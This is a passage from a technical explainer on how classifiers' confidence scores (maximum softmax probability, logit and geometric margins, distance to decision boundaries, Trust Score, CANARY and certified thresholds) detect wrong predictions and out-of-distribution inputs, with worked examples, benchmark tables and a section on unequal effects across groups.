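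A language model has a decision boundary for each token in its vocabulary. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides logit differences by weight lengths to approximate how far the model's features are from the boundaries of tokens the model did not output. The features were closer to these boundaries in hallucinated responses than in other responses.

### Margins when the data shift

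Liang and colleagues proposed two scores that don't use softmax. The first is the logit margin, which they call the confidence margin and which a 1989 handwriting-recognition system had already used to reject inputs. The second, the "geometric margin", is calculated by dividing each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector and subtracting the second-highest result from the highest. This score compares the input's distances to the surfaces where each class's own logit is 0. Crossing such a surface need not change the label, so the geometric margin is not the distance to the decision boundary, despite its name.

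In their simplest example, the geometric margin does rank inputs by true distance. Four classes of points each cluster in one quarter of a plane, and the boundaries are the two axes. Two points in the same quarter show how the MSP can give a different order. (The values follow from the weights and spread that Liang and colleagues specify.)

| Point | Distance to boundary | MSP | True chance that the label is right |
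|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.72 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.365 | 0.89 |

Ranking by MSP rejects the second point first, although it is farther from a boundary and more likely to have the right label. Its MSP is lower because it lies near the centre, where all four logits are close together and the probability is split among the four classes.

At a temperature of 0.15, the softmax values in this example equal the true probabilities, and the MSP ranks the two points correctly. Liang and colleagues object that nothing determines the right scale for a real network's logits. Each of their two margins ranks points the same way at every scale, so an operator doesn't need to find the right one.

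They also tested a network called EVA on ImageNet. The table gives its average error rate across thresholds that accept up to 10% of the images. A good score should leave very few errors in this range.

| Test images | Logit margin | Geometric margin | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.27% | 3.20% |
| With distorted photographs added | 0.24% | 0.37% | 4.52% |
| With photographs of unknown classes added | 1.04% | 1.20% | 13.1% |

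The margins did far better, but geometry seems to have contributed little, since the plain logit margin did slightly better than the geometric one.

On other data, the advantage was small or absent. For wildlife photographs that included new locations, this error rate was 1.84% with either margin and 1.38% with the MSP. For Amazon reviews that included new users, it was between 1.83% and 1.88% with all three scores.

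Liang and colleagues also shifted the points in the four-class example at random. When the shifts were at most 0.5 in each coordinate, most errors stayed near a boundary and the geometric margin still identified them best. Shifts of up to 2 thoroughly mixed the classes, and the geometric margin lost its advantage at high coverage. They consider this less of a concern because nobody should deploy a classifier that performs so badly. Still, distance can fail when a shift is large enough to carry an input deep into the wrong region.

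### Estimating distance in input space

A change in feature space may not correspond to any possible photograph. Distance in input space measures changes to the pixels themselves, so it is easier to interpret, but it is much harder to compute because the boundary there is curved. Ngnawé and colleagues note that exact methods work only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations.

The quickest estimate treats the network as linear around the input. It uses gradients, which give the rate at which a logit changes as each pixel changes:

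estimated distance = (logit of i − logit of j) ÷ length of (gradient of logit i − gradient of logit j)

If the cat logit is 2 above the dog logit and the gap can close at a rate of 4 per unit of change, the estimated distance is 0.5. For the straight boundary above, the formula gives the exact distance, 0.4. For a curved boundary, the estimate can be too high or too low.

DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016), repeats this calculation until the label changes. Each time, it estimates which class's boundary is nearest, moves the input there and recalculates the gradients at the new position (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

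Suppose that after moving a distance t towards the boundary, the remaining logit margin is 2 − 2t + 0.25t². The margin starts at 2 and falls at an initial rate of 2, so the first estimate of the distance to the boundary is 1. At t = 1 the margin is still 0.25 and is falling at a rate of 1.5. The next step therefore adds 0.17, which brings the estimate to about 1.17, very close to the true crossing. In a real network, the direction can also change at each step.

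A user who sees only a classifier's labels can search for the decision boundary without gradients. The search starts with one image labelled "cat" and another labelled "dog", tests the image halfway between them, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten tests locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the original line. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search along randomly chosen directions.

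DeepFool and label-only search both give an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If a change of length 0.5 flips the label, the true distance is at most 0.5, but a shorter change may exist in a direction that the search didn't try. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also uses deliberately misleading inputs and gets only an upper bound. A weak search therefore makes a label look more stable, and so more trustworthy, than it is.

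The result also depends on how one measures the size of a change. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values. Changing each by 8/255, about 3% of its range, is a change of 0.031 if size means the largest change to any single value, and 1.74 if it means Euclidean length. Ranking images by their distance to the boundary may give a different order under each measure.

### How close the boundary is

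Paiton and colleagues studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that flipped the label, then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, for up to 50 directions. The required change grew only slowly from one direction to the next. For a normally trained network, the changes became noticeable only after the fiftieth direction, so even a correctly labelled image can be close to the boundary in dozens of independent directions.

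The training method affected distance much more than the network's design or accuracy did. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to cause errors, moved the boundary farther from the inputs and made it flatter. A large average distance may therefore reflect the training method rather than a low error rate.

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate how far images were from the decision boundary as networks trained on small images of clothing and handwritten digits. After the first pass through the data, accuracy generally improved even as the images moved closer to the boundary on average. Training images and unseen test images were about equally far from it. Mouton studied many networks and reports that a large margin often does not correlate strongly with a network's error rate.

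Comparisons within one network are more encouraging. Mickisch and colleagues found that images the network misclassified were, on average, much closer to the boundary than those it classified correctly. They suggest that training moves the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them, which leaves many of the remaining errors just on the wrong side.

Searching for the boundary is slow, so Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit margin could replace the estimated distance. For each of 32 adversarially trained networks, they ranked images by both measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. If there are no ties, the two measures put between 64% and 93% of image pairs in the same order.

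For 30 of the networks, the correlation was at least 0.68, and the logit margin could be used to find images whose label an attacker could flip by changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The AUROC for this task was above 92% for each of these networks, but 67% and 83% for the other two. One of those two was among the networks most resistant to attack, so resistance does not guarantee that the logit margin is a good substitute for distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate distance using the features, which raised the two networks' correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. Distance itself is harder to use with normally trained networks, because nearly all of their images are close to the boundary.

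### What a label change requires

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove an exact relation between the logit margin and label changes. When someone alters an input, every logit may move. Call the length of the whole list of movements the logit displacement. If the label changes, then:

logit margin before the change ≤ √2 × logit displacement

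The proof takes three steps, and the cat photograph can stand for any input.

1. The label changes only if some rival class catches up with cat. Every rival starts at least one logit margin below cat, so the fall in the cat logit plus the rise in the rival's must be at least the logit margin.
2. Let p be the size of the cat logit's movement and q the size of the rival's. Then p + q is at least the logit margin. Since (p − q)² cannot be negative, (p + q)² is at most 2(p² + q²), so p + q is at most √2 × √(p² + q²).
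3. The displacement includes these two movements and those of all other classes, so √(p² + q²) is at most the displacement. Combining the steps gives the inequality.

No number smaller than √2 would work. If the photograph's cat logit falls from 3 to 2 and its dog logit rises from 1 to 2, the two logits tie. The displacement is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.414, and multiplying it by √2 gives 2, the original logit margin.

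The inequality can also give a lower bound on distance in input space. Suppose a network's logits can never move by more than L times the length of the change to the input. The label cannot change until the input has moved by at least the logit margin divided by (√2 × L). With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the boundary is at least 0.14 away. Kalita and Singh credit this bound to earlier work. It is hard to use because computing a good value of L for a deep network is very difficult.

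Their own "no-flip certificate" avoids using L by measuring displacements directly. They apply six mild changes to a set of calibration images: a small rotation, brighter pixels, added noise, higher contrast, blur and JPEG compression. For each image they record √2 times the largest displacement. With 1,000 calibration images and a risk limit of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. A new image gets a certificate if its logit margin is above the threshold.

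A certified image can flip only if √2 times its largest displacement exceeds the threshold. If new images resemble the calibration images, the chance of this is at most 5%. The method needs no labels for the calibration images and no altered copies of the new image.

In 84 runs, the share of images that received a certificate and then flipped never exceeded the limit. At the 5% limit, it averaged 0.02% and reached 0.3% in the worst run. But only 23% of images received a certificate on average, with coverage ranging from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on a set of larger photographs. The 5% limit is a share of all images, not just the certified ones, and covers only these six changes.

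Predictions on certified images were correct more often than the rest (98.9% compared with 82.6%). But the certificate guarantees only that the label will probably stay the same under a mild change. Among predictions with similar logit margins, the size of the displacement distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 51.5%.

### Stable but wrong

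No formula for distance uses the correct label. If the input (1, 1) in the linear example belongs to the other class, it is still 0.4 from the boundary, and the classifier will still mislabel it after any change shorter than that. Ngnawé and colleagues make the same point about scores for detecting fragile labels, noting that an input close to the boundary could be on either side of it.

Kalita and Singh found many such errors in a set of retinal scans with four classes, one normal and three showing disease. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its final layer on the scans. It labelled 62.9% of the test scans correctly but kept its original label in 91.3% of the tests that made mild changes to the scans. One of the six changes, a rotation, had no effect on these small images, so the figure for the other five is about 90%. Even if every label that changed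 had been wrong, the wrong predictions would still have kept their labels about 72% of the time.

A network trained only on retinal scans had the same problem, with 75.3% accuracy and 95.3% stability, so features learned from unrelated photographs probably don't explain it.

Part of the explanation is that class frequencies differed between the training and test sets. Normal scans made up 47% of the training data, and scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, made up 8%. In the test set, each class made up 25%. The first network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as any others. It had learned a boundary suited to data in which drusen were rare, so many drusen scans fell well inside other classes' regions.

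Kalita and Singh moved the boundary by adding ln(test share ÷ training share) to each class's logit. This raised the drusen logit by 1.14 and lowered the normal logit by 0.64, so a drusen scan labelled "normal" would change to "drusen" if its drusen logit was the second highest and less than about 1.78 below the normal logit. Across all the networks they tested on these scans, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. They also used a consistency score, which combines label stability with how little the MSP moves. The gap between this score and accuracy shrank from 26 to 16 percentage points, and the remaining 16 points are unexplained.

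They then produced the same kind of error deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data. They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of all ten classes. It recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time, yet its labels for them stayed the same under mild changes 82% of the time.

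## How well the scores pick out wrong predictions

Wrong predictions usually have a lower maximum softmax probability (MSP) than correct ones, and few newer scores detect errors much better than MSP does. But a threshold that catches most errors can flag more correct predictions than wrong ones, and some errors have such a high MSP that no practical threshold catches them.

### The original test

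Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier, ran it on test examples, and measured how well the MSP alone separated its right predictions from its wrong ones. They repeated the test on several kinds of images and text.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average MSP of wrong predictions | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 97% | 86% | 48% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 93% | 80% | 43% |
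| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 87% | 66% | 62% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 82% | 74% | 36% |
| Newsgroup messages, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 89% | 53% | 42% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 89% | 69% | 53% |

The AUROC can be high even when wrong predictions have a high average MSP. The digit classifier's errors had an average MSP of 86%, but nearly all its right predictions scored higher still. As a result, a randomly chosen error scored lower than a randomly chosen right prediction 97% of the time, which is an AUROC of 97%.

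On the three image tasks, the AUROC was lower where the classifier made more errors. The AUROC was lowest on the film reviews. That task has only two classes, so the MSP cannot fall below 50%, and the average of 74% for wrong predictions is about halfway between 50% and 100%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, about the error rate in the CIFAR-10 test. A threshold that catches 80% of the errors and also flags 10% of the right predictions will flag 400 errors and 950 right predictions. Only about 30% of the flagged predictions are wrong, because the classifier makes 19 times as many right predictions as wrong ones.

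This can happen even with an AUROC of 93%. If the scores of right and wrong predictions each follow a bell curve with the same spread, a threshold that flags 10% of the right predictions at that AUROC also flags about 80% of the wrong ones, as in the example.

The alarms are still useful because they reduce the error rate among accepted predictions from 5% to 1.2% (100 of 8,650). Whether this is worth 950 unnecessary reviews depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm an error does.

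The last column of the table gives average precision, which is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the errors. Flagging at random would give an average precision equal to the error rate. The MSP did far better than that on every task, but on average fewer than half of the flagged digits and CIFAR-10 photographs were errors. CIFAR-100 had the lowest AUROC of the three image tasks but the highest average precision, because errors there were common.

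Gogulapati published error counts for a single network, which mislabelled 708 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 92.3% for telling wrong predictions from correct ones.

| Images flagged, lowest MSP first | Errors among them | Share of alarms that are real | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 425 | 43% | 3.1% |
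| 2,000 | 610 | 31% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 665 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 700 | 14% | 0.2% |

The first 1,000 reviews find 425 errors, and the last 2,000 find only 35. Eight errors remain in the half of the images with the highest MSPs.

A system misses many more errors if it can tolerate few false alarms. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that recognise human actions from video and from the motion between frames. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted between 52% and 77% of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset.

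### The Trust Score

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the classifier's output. Jiang and colleagues proposed the Trust Score, which instead checks each prediction against labelled training examples in four steps.

1. Within each class, measure the distance from every training example to its tenth-nearest neighbour. A large distance means that the example lies in a sparse region and may be an outlier.
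2. Discard a chosen share of each class, starting with the examples in the sparsest regions.
3. For a new input, find the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the nearest remaining cat is at a distance of 2 from the cat photograph, the nearest dog at 3 and the nearest fox at 5. The label "cat" gets a Trust Score of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If the classifier had labelled the photograph "dog", the score would be 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. A score below 1 means that another class is nearer than the predicted one.

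The Trust Score is a ratio of distances to examples and does not use the classifier's decision boundary. It can therefore catch some of the stable errors that distance to the boundary misses. For example, a photograph may lie deep inside the region that the classifier labels "dog" while its nearest neighbours are all cats. Its distance to the boundary would make the label look safe, but its Trust Score would be low.

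Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee about the Trust Score. It compares the classifier with the best possible one, which always chooses the most probable class. The main assumption is that if an input is nearer to the dense region of one class than to that of another by a large enough ratio, the nearer class is more probable. If the required ratio is 0.8, for example, then with unlimited training data:

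- a Trust Score below 0.8 means that the prediction differs from that of the best possible classifier
- a Trust Score above 1.25 (which is 1 ÷ 0.8) means that the two agree
- a Trust Score between 0.8 and 1.25 carries no guarantee.

With limited data, the range without a guarantee is wider. The guarantee also depends largely on the assumption, which already links closeness to probability. A prediction that agrees with the best possible classifier can still be wrong, because even that classifier mislabels some ambiguous photographs. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that the Trust Score can identify unreasonable decisions but not necessarily errors.

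They tested it on five small benchmark datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It identified both right and wrong predictions more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence scores did. Its lead shrank as a digit classifier trained for longer and became more accurate.

On larger image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the Trust Score gave little or no improvement. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". Changing which network layer was used to compute the distances had little effect. Distances are less informative when inputs have many dimensions, and CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

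Later tests on images gave similar results. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found that the Trust Score did well on some medical datasets but much worse than the MSP on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the networks' features separated the classes less cleanly. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used each of five networks to compare scores on 77 sets of altered or unusual photographs. The Trust Score's AUROC matched or exceeded that of the MSP in only 17 of the 385 comparisons.

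Neighbours may be more useful when combined with the classifier's output. The method in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* trains a small network on the softmax values and the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class. It outperformed the Trust Score on tabular and image data. On one tabular dataset, the classifier's output alone was more informative than the neighbours alone.

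### Errors from different sources

A score that works on ordinary test images may fail when the images change. Jaeger and colleagues compared the MSP with newer scores on six image datasets. They tested the scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar kinds of a known class (such as a species of ape missing from the training data), and entirely new classes.

The measure used here is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the ten invented predictions A to J, ranked by MSP, the AURC is 18%. A perfect ordering would still give 6.5%, because a system that accepts every prediction also accepts the errors.

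AURC takes the classifier's accuracy into account, which matters when a scoring method also changes the classifier. Monte Carlo dropout does this by running the network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. A rival method, ConfidNet, trains an extra network to estimate the probability the classifier gave the correct class. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the networks with dropout made fewer errors, and their AURC on CIFAR-100 was lower, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

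No method from the literature beat the softmax scores across the full range of errors. The table compares the MSP with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the known classes, adjusted for how the features vary. Both use a vision transformer and CIFAR-100.

| Test images | AURC of the MSP | AURC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
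| Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes (from CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 21.9% |

Mahalanobis distance was better only when the inputs came from classes the classifier had not been trained on. Researchers developed it mainly to find such inputs, which is a different task from detecting when the classifier mislabels an input from a class it was trained on.

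Averaging the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over dropout runs often improved on the plain MSP, but not reliably. When a vision transformer classified tissue images from an unfamiliar source, dropout worsened the AURC from 6.3% to 30.4%.

Bernhardt and colleagues similarly found that none of the newer scores consistently beat the softmax baseline on ordinary medical images. They compared nine scores on six datasets, including tissue slides, CT scans, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks with the same dropout setting even when the score did not use dropout. The result held when they repeated the main comparisons with two other network designs. Averaging several networks produced more accurate labels but did not consistently make the remaining errors easier to find.

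The scores detected errors better than chance on every dataset, with AUROCs above 75%. But Bernhardt and colleagues warn that on most datasets the scores missed a large share of errors, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of correct predictions. A hospital that refers low-scoring scans to a specialist would therefore still miss wrong predictions with high scores.

### What the level of the logits adds

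Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and some newer scores use it. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all classes, though some researchers define it with a minus sign. Another score is the highest logit.

In 2026, Kalita and Singh compared these scores on four image datasets. They used four convolutional networks pretrained on other photographs and trained only a new final layer for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, averaged over the networks and three repetitions.

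| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (larger photographs) | Natural and urban scenes | Retinal scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.3% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 77.8% | 87.6% |
| Logit margin | 88.3% | 95.0% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 87.4% |
| Entropy | 87.3% | 94.0% | 88.4% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| Highest logit | 81.3% | 91.0% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 79.4% | 89.0% | 68.6% | 76.7% | 78.4% |

The MSP and the logit margin performed almost equally well, while energy was about nine percentage points worse on average. Energy can rank an uncertain prediction above a clear one, as an invented example shows. The cat photograph, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, has a clear top class and an energy of 3.17. Another photograph, with logits of 10, 9.9 and 0, has an energy of 10.64, although its top two classes are nearly tied and its MSP is only 0.525.

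Training raises the correct class's logit above the other classes' logits but does not determine their overall level. Kalita and Singh suggest that this explains energy's poor results with their newly trained final layers. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with networks trained on video. On three of their four datasets, the MSP had an AUROC between 87% and 89%, compared with between 80% and 85% for energy. On the fourth, a set of kitchen videos, both had an AUROC of about 77%.

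The MSP and the logit margin separate correct from wrong predictions less well among the predictions they rank highest. Kalita and Singh looked only at predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, about 600 images per run, including 15 errors. For these, the logit margin's AUROC was 77.3%. An automatic system would accept these predictions, so a high AUROC over all predictions can overstate how well the scores pick out the errors among them.

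Checking whether the predicted label stays the same after mild changes to the image did not help on clean images. Kalita and Singh's consistency score had an average AUROC of 81.9% and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as the MSP. Averaging the softmax values over shifted and mirrored copies of the image raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9% for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but gave no improvement in a separate test of 13 other networks.

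On images with added noise, however, a score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the logit margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably a response to the noise. But most of the benefit of the consistency measures required labelled examples of similar noise. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined score only on clean images, adding these measures improved error detection on noisy images by just 0.9 percentage points.

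### The "blind spot" argument

Shin and Kim argue that the MSP's structure makes it miss most of the ways a network's features can change. Their main network describes each photograph with 768 features, which the MSP reduces to one number. At any point in feature space, the MSP rises fastest in one direction. The other 767 independent directions are at right angles to it, and a very small step along any of them leaves the MSP almost unchanged.

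The count of dimensions is correct, but it applies to any score that is a single number and varies smoothly. Altitude, for example, is still a good measure of height even though a walker on a hillside can always take a small step in some direction without changing it. Such a direction exists because the walker's position has two coordinates and altitude is only one number.

The true probability that a prediction is right, given all 768 features, would have the same 767 directions, because it is also a single number. Kalita and Singh use the standard result that no other score computed from the same information can rank errors better than this probability. The output of Shin and Kim's own method is also a single number. The figure of 767 therefore cannot show that the MSP loses anything useful.

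Shin and Kim acknowledge that their argument is local and gives only a necessary condition for an extra signal to help. Such a signal helps if it separates predictions that have the same MSP but different chances of being right. Suppose two groups of photographs both have an MSP of 0.84, but predictions are right 95% of the time in one group and 70% in the other. A feature that distinguishes the groups would improve the ranking. If predictions were right equally often in both groups, the feature would add nothing, however much it varied.

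To look for such a signal, Shin and Kim built a detector called CANARY. It works as follows.

1. Remove the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. These mostly separate the classes, which the MSP already reflects.
2. In the directions that remain, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class.
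3. Convert this distance and the MSP to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
4. Combine the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images. For the networks with the best MSPs, 95% of the weight goes to the MSP.

The table gives the AUROC for three of the five main networks, averaged over the 77 sets of altered or unusual photographs. It also includes fDBD, an earlier score based on distance to the decision boundaries in feature space.

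| Network | MSP | CANARY | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 81.50% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% | 83.00% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 81.06% |

CANARY separates right from wrong predictions slightly better than the MSP does. Out of 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, it orders 8 more correctly for ViT-B/16 and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. If the MSP discarded much useful information in those 767 directions, CANARY recovered little of it.

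CANARY rarely makes the ranking worse. It matched or beat the MSP's AUROC in 379 of 385 comparisons, and its largest loss was 0.02 percentage points. The gain was larger where the MSP was weaker, even between two versions of the same network. CANARY added 0.08 points on the altered images for the version where the MSP had an AUROC of 87.8% on ordinary images, and 0.42 points for the version where the MSP had 86.5%.

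The boundary-based score was worse than the MSP for all three networks in the table. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it did better than the MSP and CANARY. For one network, its AUROC was 80.1%, compared with 79.2% for the MSP and 79.6% for CANARY. Distance to the decision boundary can therefore be the better score on some data, but an operator would need to test it first.

Adding a distance can also make a score worse at picking out wrong predictions. Gogulapati combined the MSP and entropy with the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. This lowered the AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1% and raised the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted images from 8 to 34. Unlike CANARY, this method kept the directions that separate the classes and did not choose its weights to improve the ranking. Gogulapati suggests that the MSPs of the top-ranked images differ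 so little that noise in the distance can easily reorder the images.

CANARY cannot detect a wrong prediction when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class. If a fox has all the features of a typical cat, its distance to the training cats is small and its MSP for "cat" is high.

### Certifying a threshold

Even when a score ranks predictions well, an operator still has to choose a threshold. Trying many thresholds on labelled examples and picking the one that looks best is risky, because one may look good by luck. Gogulapati's ShiftGuard study uses a standard correction for this.

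1. Before looking at the calibration labels, fix the candidates. Gogulapati compared five scores, with 21 thresholds for each and calibration sets of three sizes, which makes 315 combinations.
2. For each combination, count the accepted calibration images and the errors among them. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from these counts.
3. Make each bound strict enough that the chance of any of the 315 being too low is at most 5%. Each one may then fail with a probability of only 0.05 ÷ 315, or about 0.016%.
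4. Among the thresholds whose bound meets the target, choose the one that accepts the most calibration images.

With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, the chosen MSP threshold accepted 845 images, of which 15 were wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8% and its upper bound was 4.0%, so the threshold qualified. On the 10,000 test images, it accepted 84.8%, with an error rate of 2.1%. This is below the 5% target because the guarantee has to cover all 315 combinations.

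Small calibration sets make certification much harder. Even a threshold that accepts no errors must accept at least 171 calibration images before its bound falls to 5%. Without the correction for 315 combinations, 59 would be enough. The table gives the share of test images accepted at the 5% target.

| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
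| Distance to the class average | Not certified | Not certified | 62.0% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | Not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

A weaker score places more errors among its most trusted predictions, and each of those errors raises the bound. With 250 images, no threshold could be certified for either score that used distance, so a system using either one would have to reject everything.

The guarantee covers the average error rate on future images from the same source, not the chance that a particular prediction is right. Gogulapati trained only one network on one dataset and did not test it on changed data. Resampling the test images showed that the harm from adding distance was too large to be explained by which images were in the test set, but it cannot show whether a second training run would give the same result.

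### Unequal effects on groups

Rejecting uncertain predictions can lower the overall error rate while raising it for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found across five image and text datasets that it could widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups, and that it sometimes reduced accuracy for the group whose accuracy was already lowest.

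In an invented example, a classifier serves two groups of patients, with 90% in group A and 10% in group B. Each prediction's signed margin is its logit margin, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. The signed margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 1.5 for group A and −0.25 for group B. The sign is not available when the system decides which predictions to accept, so it accepts every prediction with a logit margin above 1, right or wrong.

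| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the system accepts everything | 93.3% | 40.1% | 88.0% |
| Share accepted at a margin above 1 | 69.8% | 33.2% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy among accepted predictions | 99.1% | 31.8% | 95.7% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 88.0% to 95.7%, but accuracy for group B falls from 40.1% to 31.8%. Most of group B's large-margin predictions are wrong, so rejecting small-margin predictions removes a larger share of its right predictions than of its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this general kind, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below 50%.

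The relative gap between groups can also widen when every group's error rate falls. If group B's curve were centred on 0.5, its error rate would fall from 31% to 18%, and group A's would fall from 6.7% to 0.9%. Group B's error rate would then be about 20 times group A's, up from about 5 times.

Accuracy below 50% for one group is not far-fetched: Kalita and Singh's networks missed most of the retinal scans with drusen.

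Certifying that the overall error rate meets a target does not prevent this. In the table, 4.3% of all accepted predictions are wrong, which meets a 5% target, but 68% of the accepted predictions for group B are wrong. When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy across groups, rejecting uncertain predictions improved accuracy for every group.

An operator could also certify each group separately, but this needs labelled examples from each. A calibration set of 1,000 patients would include only about 100 from group B. Under Gogulapati's correction, that is too few to certify a 5% error rate for the group even if every prediction were right.

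## How well the scores pick out inputs unlike the training data

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is usually lower for inputs from unknown classes than for inputs from known ones. The gap is wide when the unknown class looks nothing like the training data, and it narrows as the resemblance to a known class increases. Newer scores, including some based on distance to the decision boundary, have mostly improved detection of the dissimilar classes, which are easier to detect.

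### What counts as out-of-distribution

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed that earlier work had not formally defined "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Their definition compares two sources of data, each made up of inputs paired with their correct labels. A source is OOD if almost all of its pairs fall in a region where the familiar source has practically none. A set of animal photographs never pairs a picture of a car with the label "car", so cars are OOD for an animal classifier, while a strange-looking cat is only a rare example of the familiar data.

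Many experiments use a looser definition, in which any input from a different source than the training data is OOD. This covers new classes (semantic shift) and known classes with a new appearance (covariate shift), which call for different responses. For the classifier of cats, dogs and foxes:

| Input | Kind | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal that could be a cat or a fox | Familiar but ambiguous | Ask a person to choose between the two |
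| Pencil drawing of a cat | Known class, new appearance | Label it "cat" if possible |
| Clear photograph of a wolf | New class, near OOD | Reject it, because no label is right |
| Clear photograph of a truck | New class, far OOD | Reject it |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a score to separate familiar inputs, which resemble the training data, from those that don't. A perfect OOD detector would accept a familiar input that the classifier mislabelled, such as a blurred photo of an animal, but a perfect error detector would reject it. One score could do both jobs perfectly only if it ranked correct predictions first, familiar errors next and OOD inputs last, with a separate threshold for each job.

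In practice, the scores do not separate images unlike the training data from familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data and found that a group of low-confidence errors on familiar images had the same range of scores as out-of-distribution images. A system that treated every low-scoring image as a new class would misclassify these familiar images too.

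The line between near and far OOD is partly a convention. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other small photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, which makes similarity hard to judge, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect. On ImageNet, near OOD is therefore harder to detect than far OOD by definition. Some detectors perform poorly even on inputs very unlike the training data, so *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" category.

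### The first results

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP as an OOD detector by mixing each classifier's ordinary test data with inputs from elsewhere.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average MSP of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
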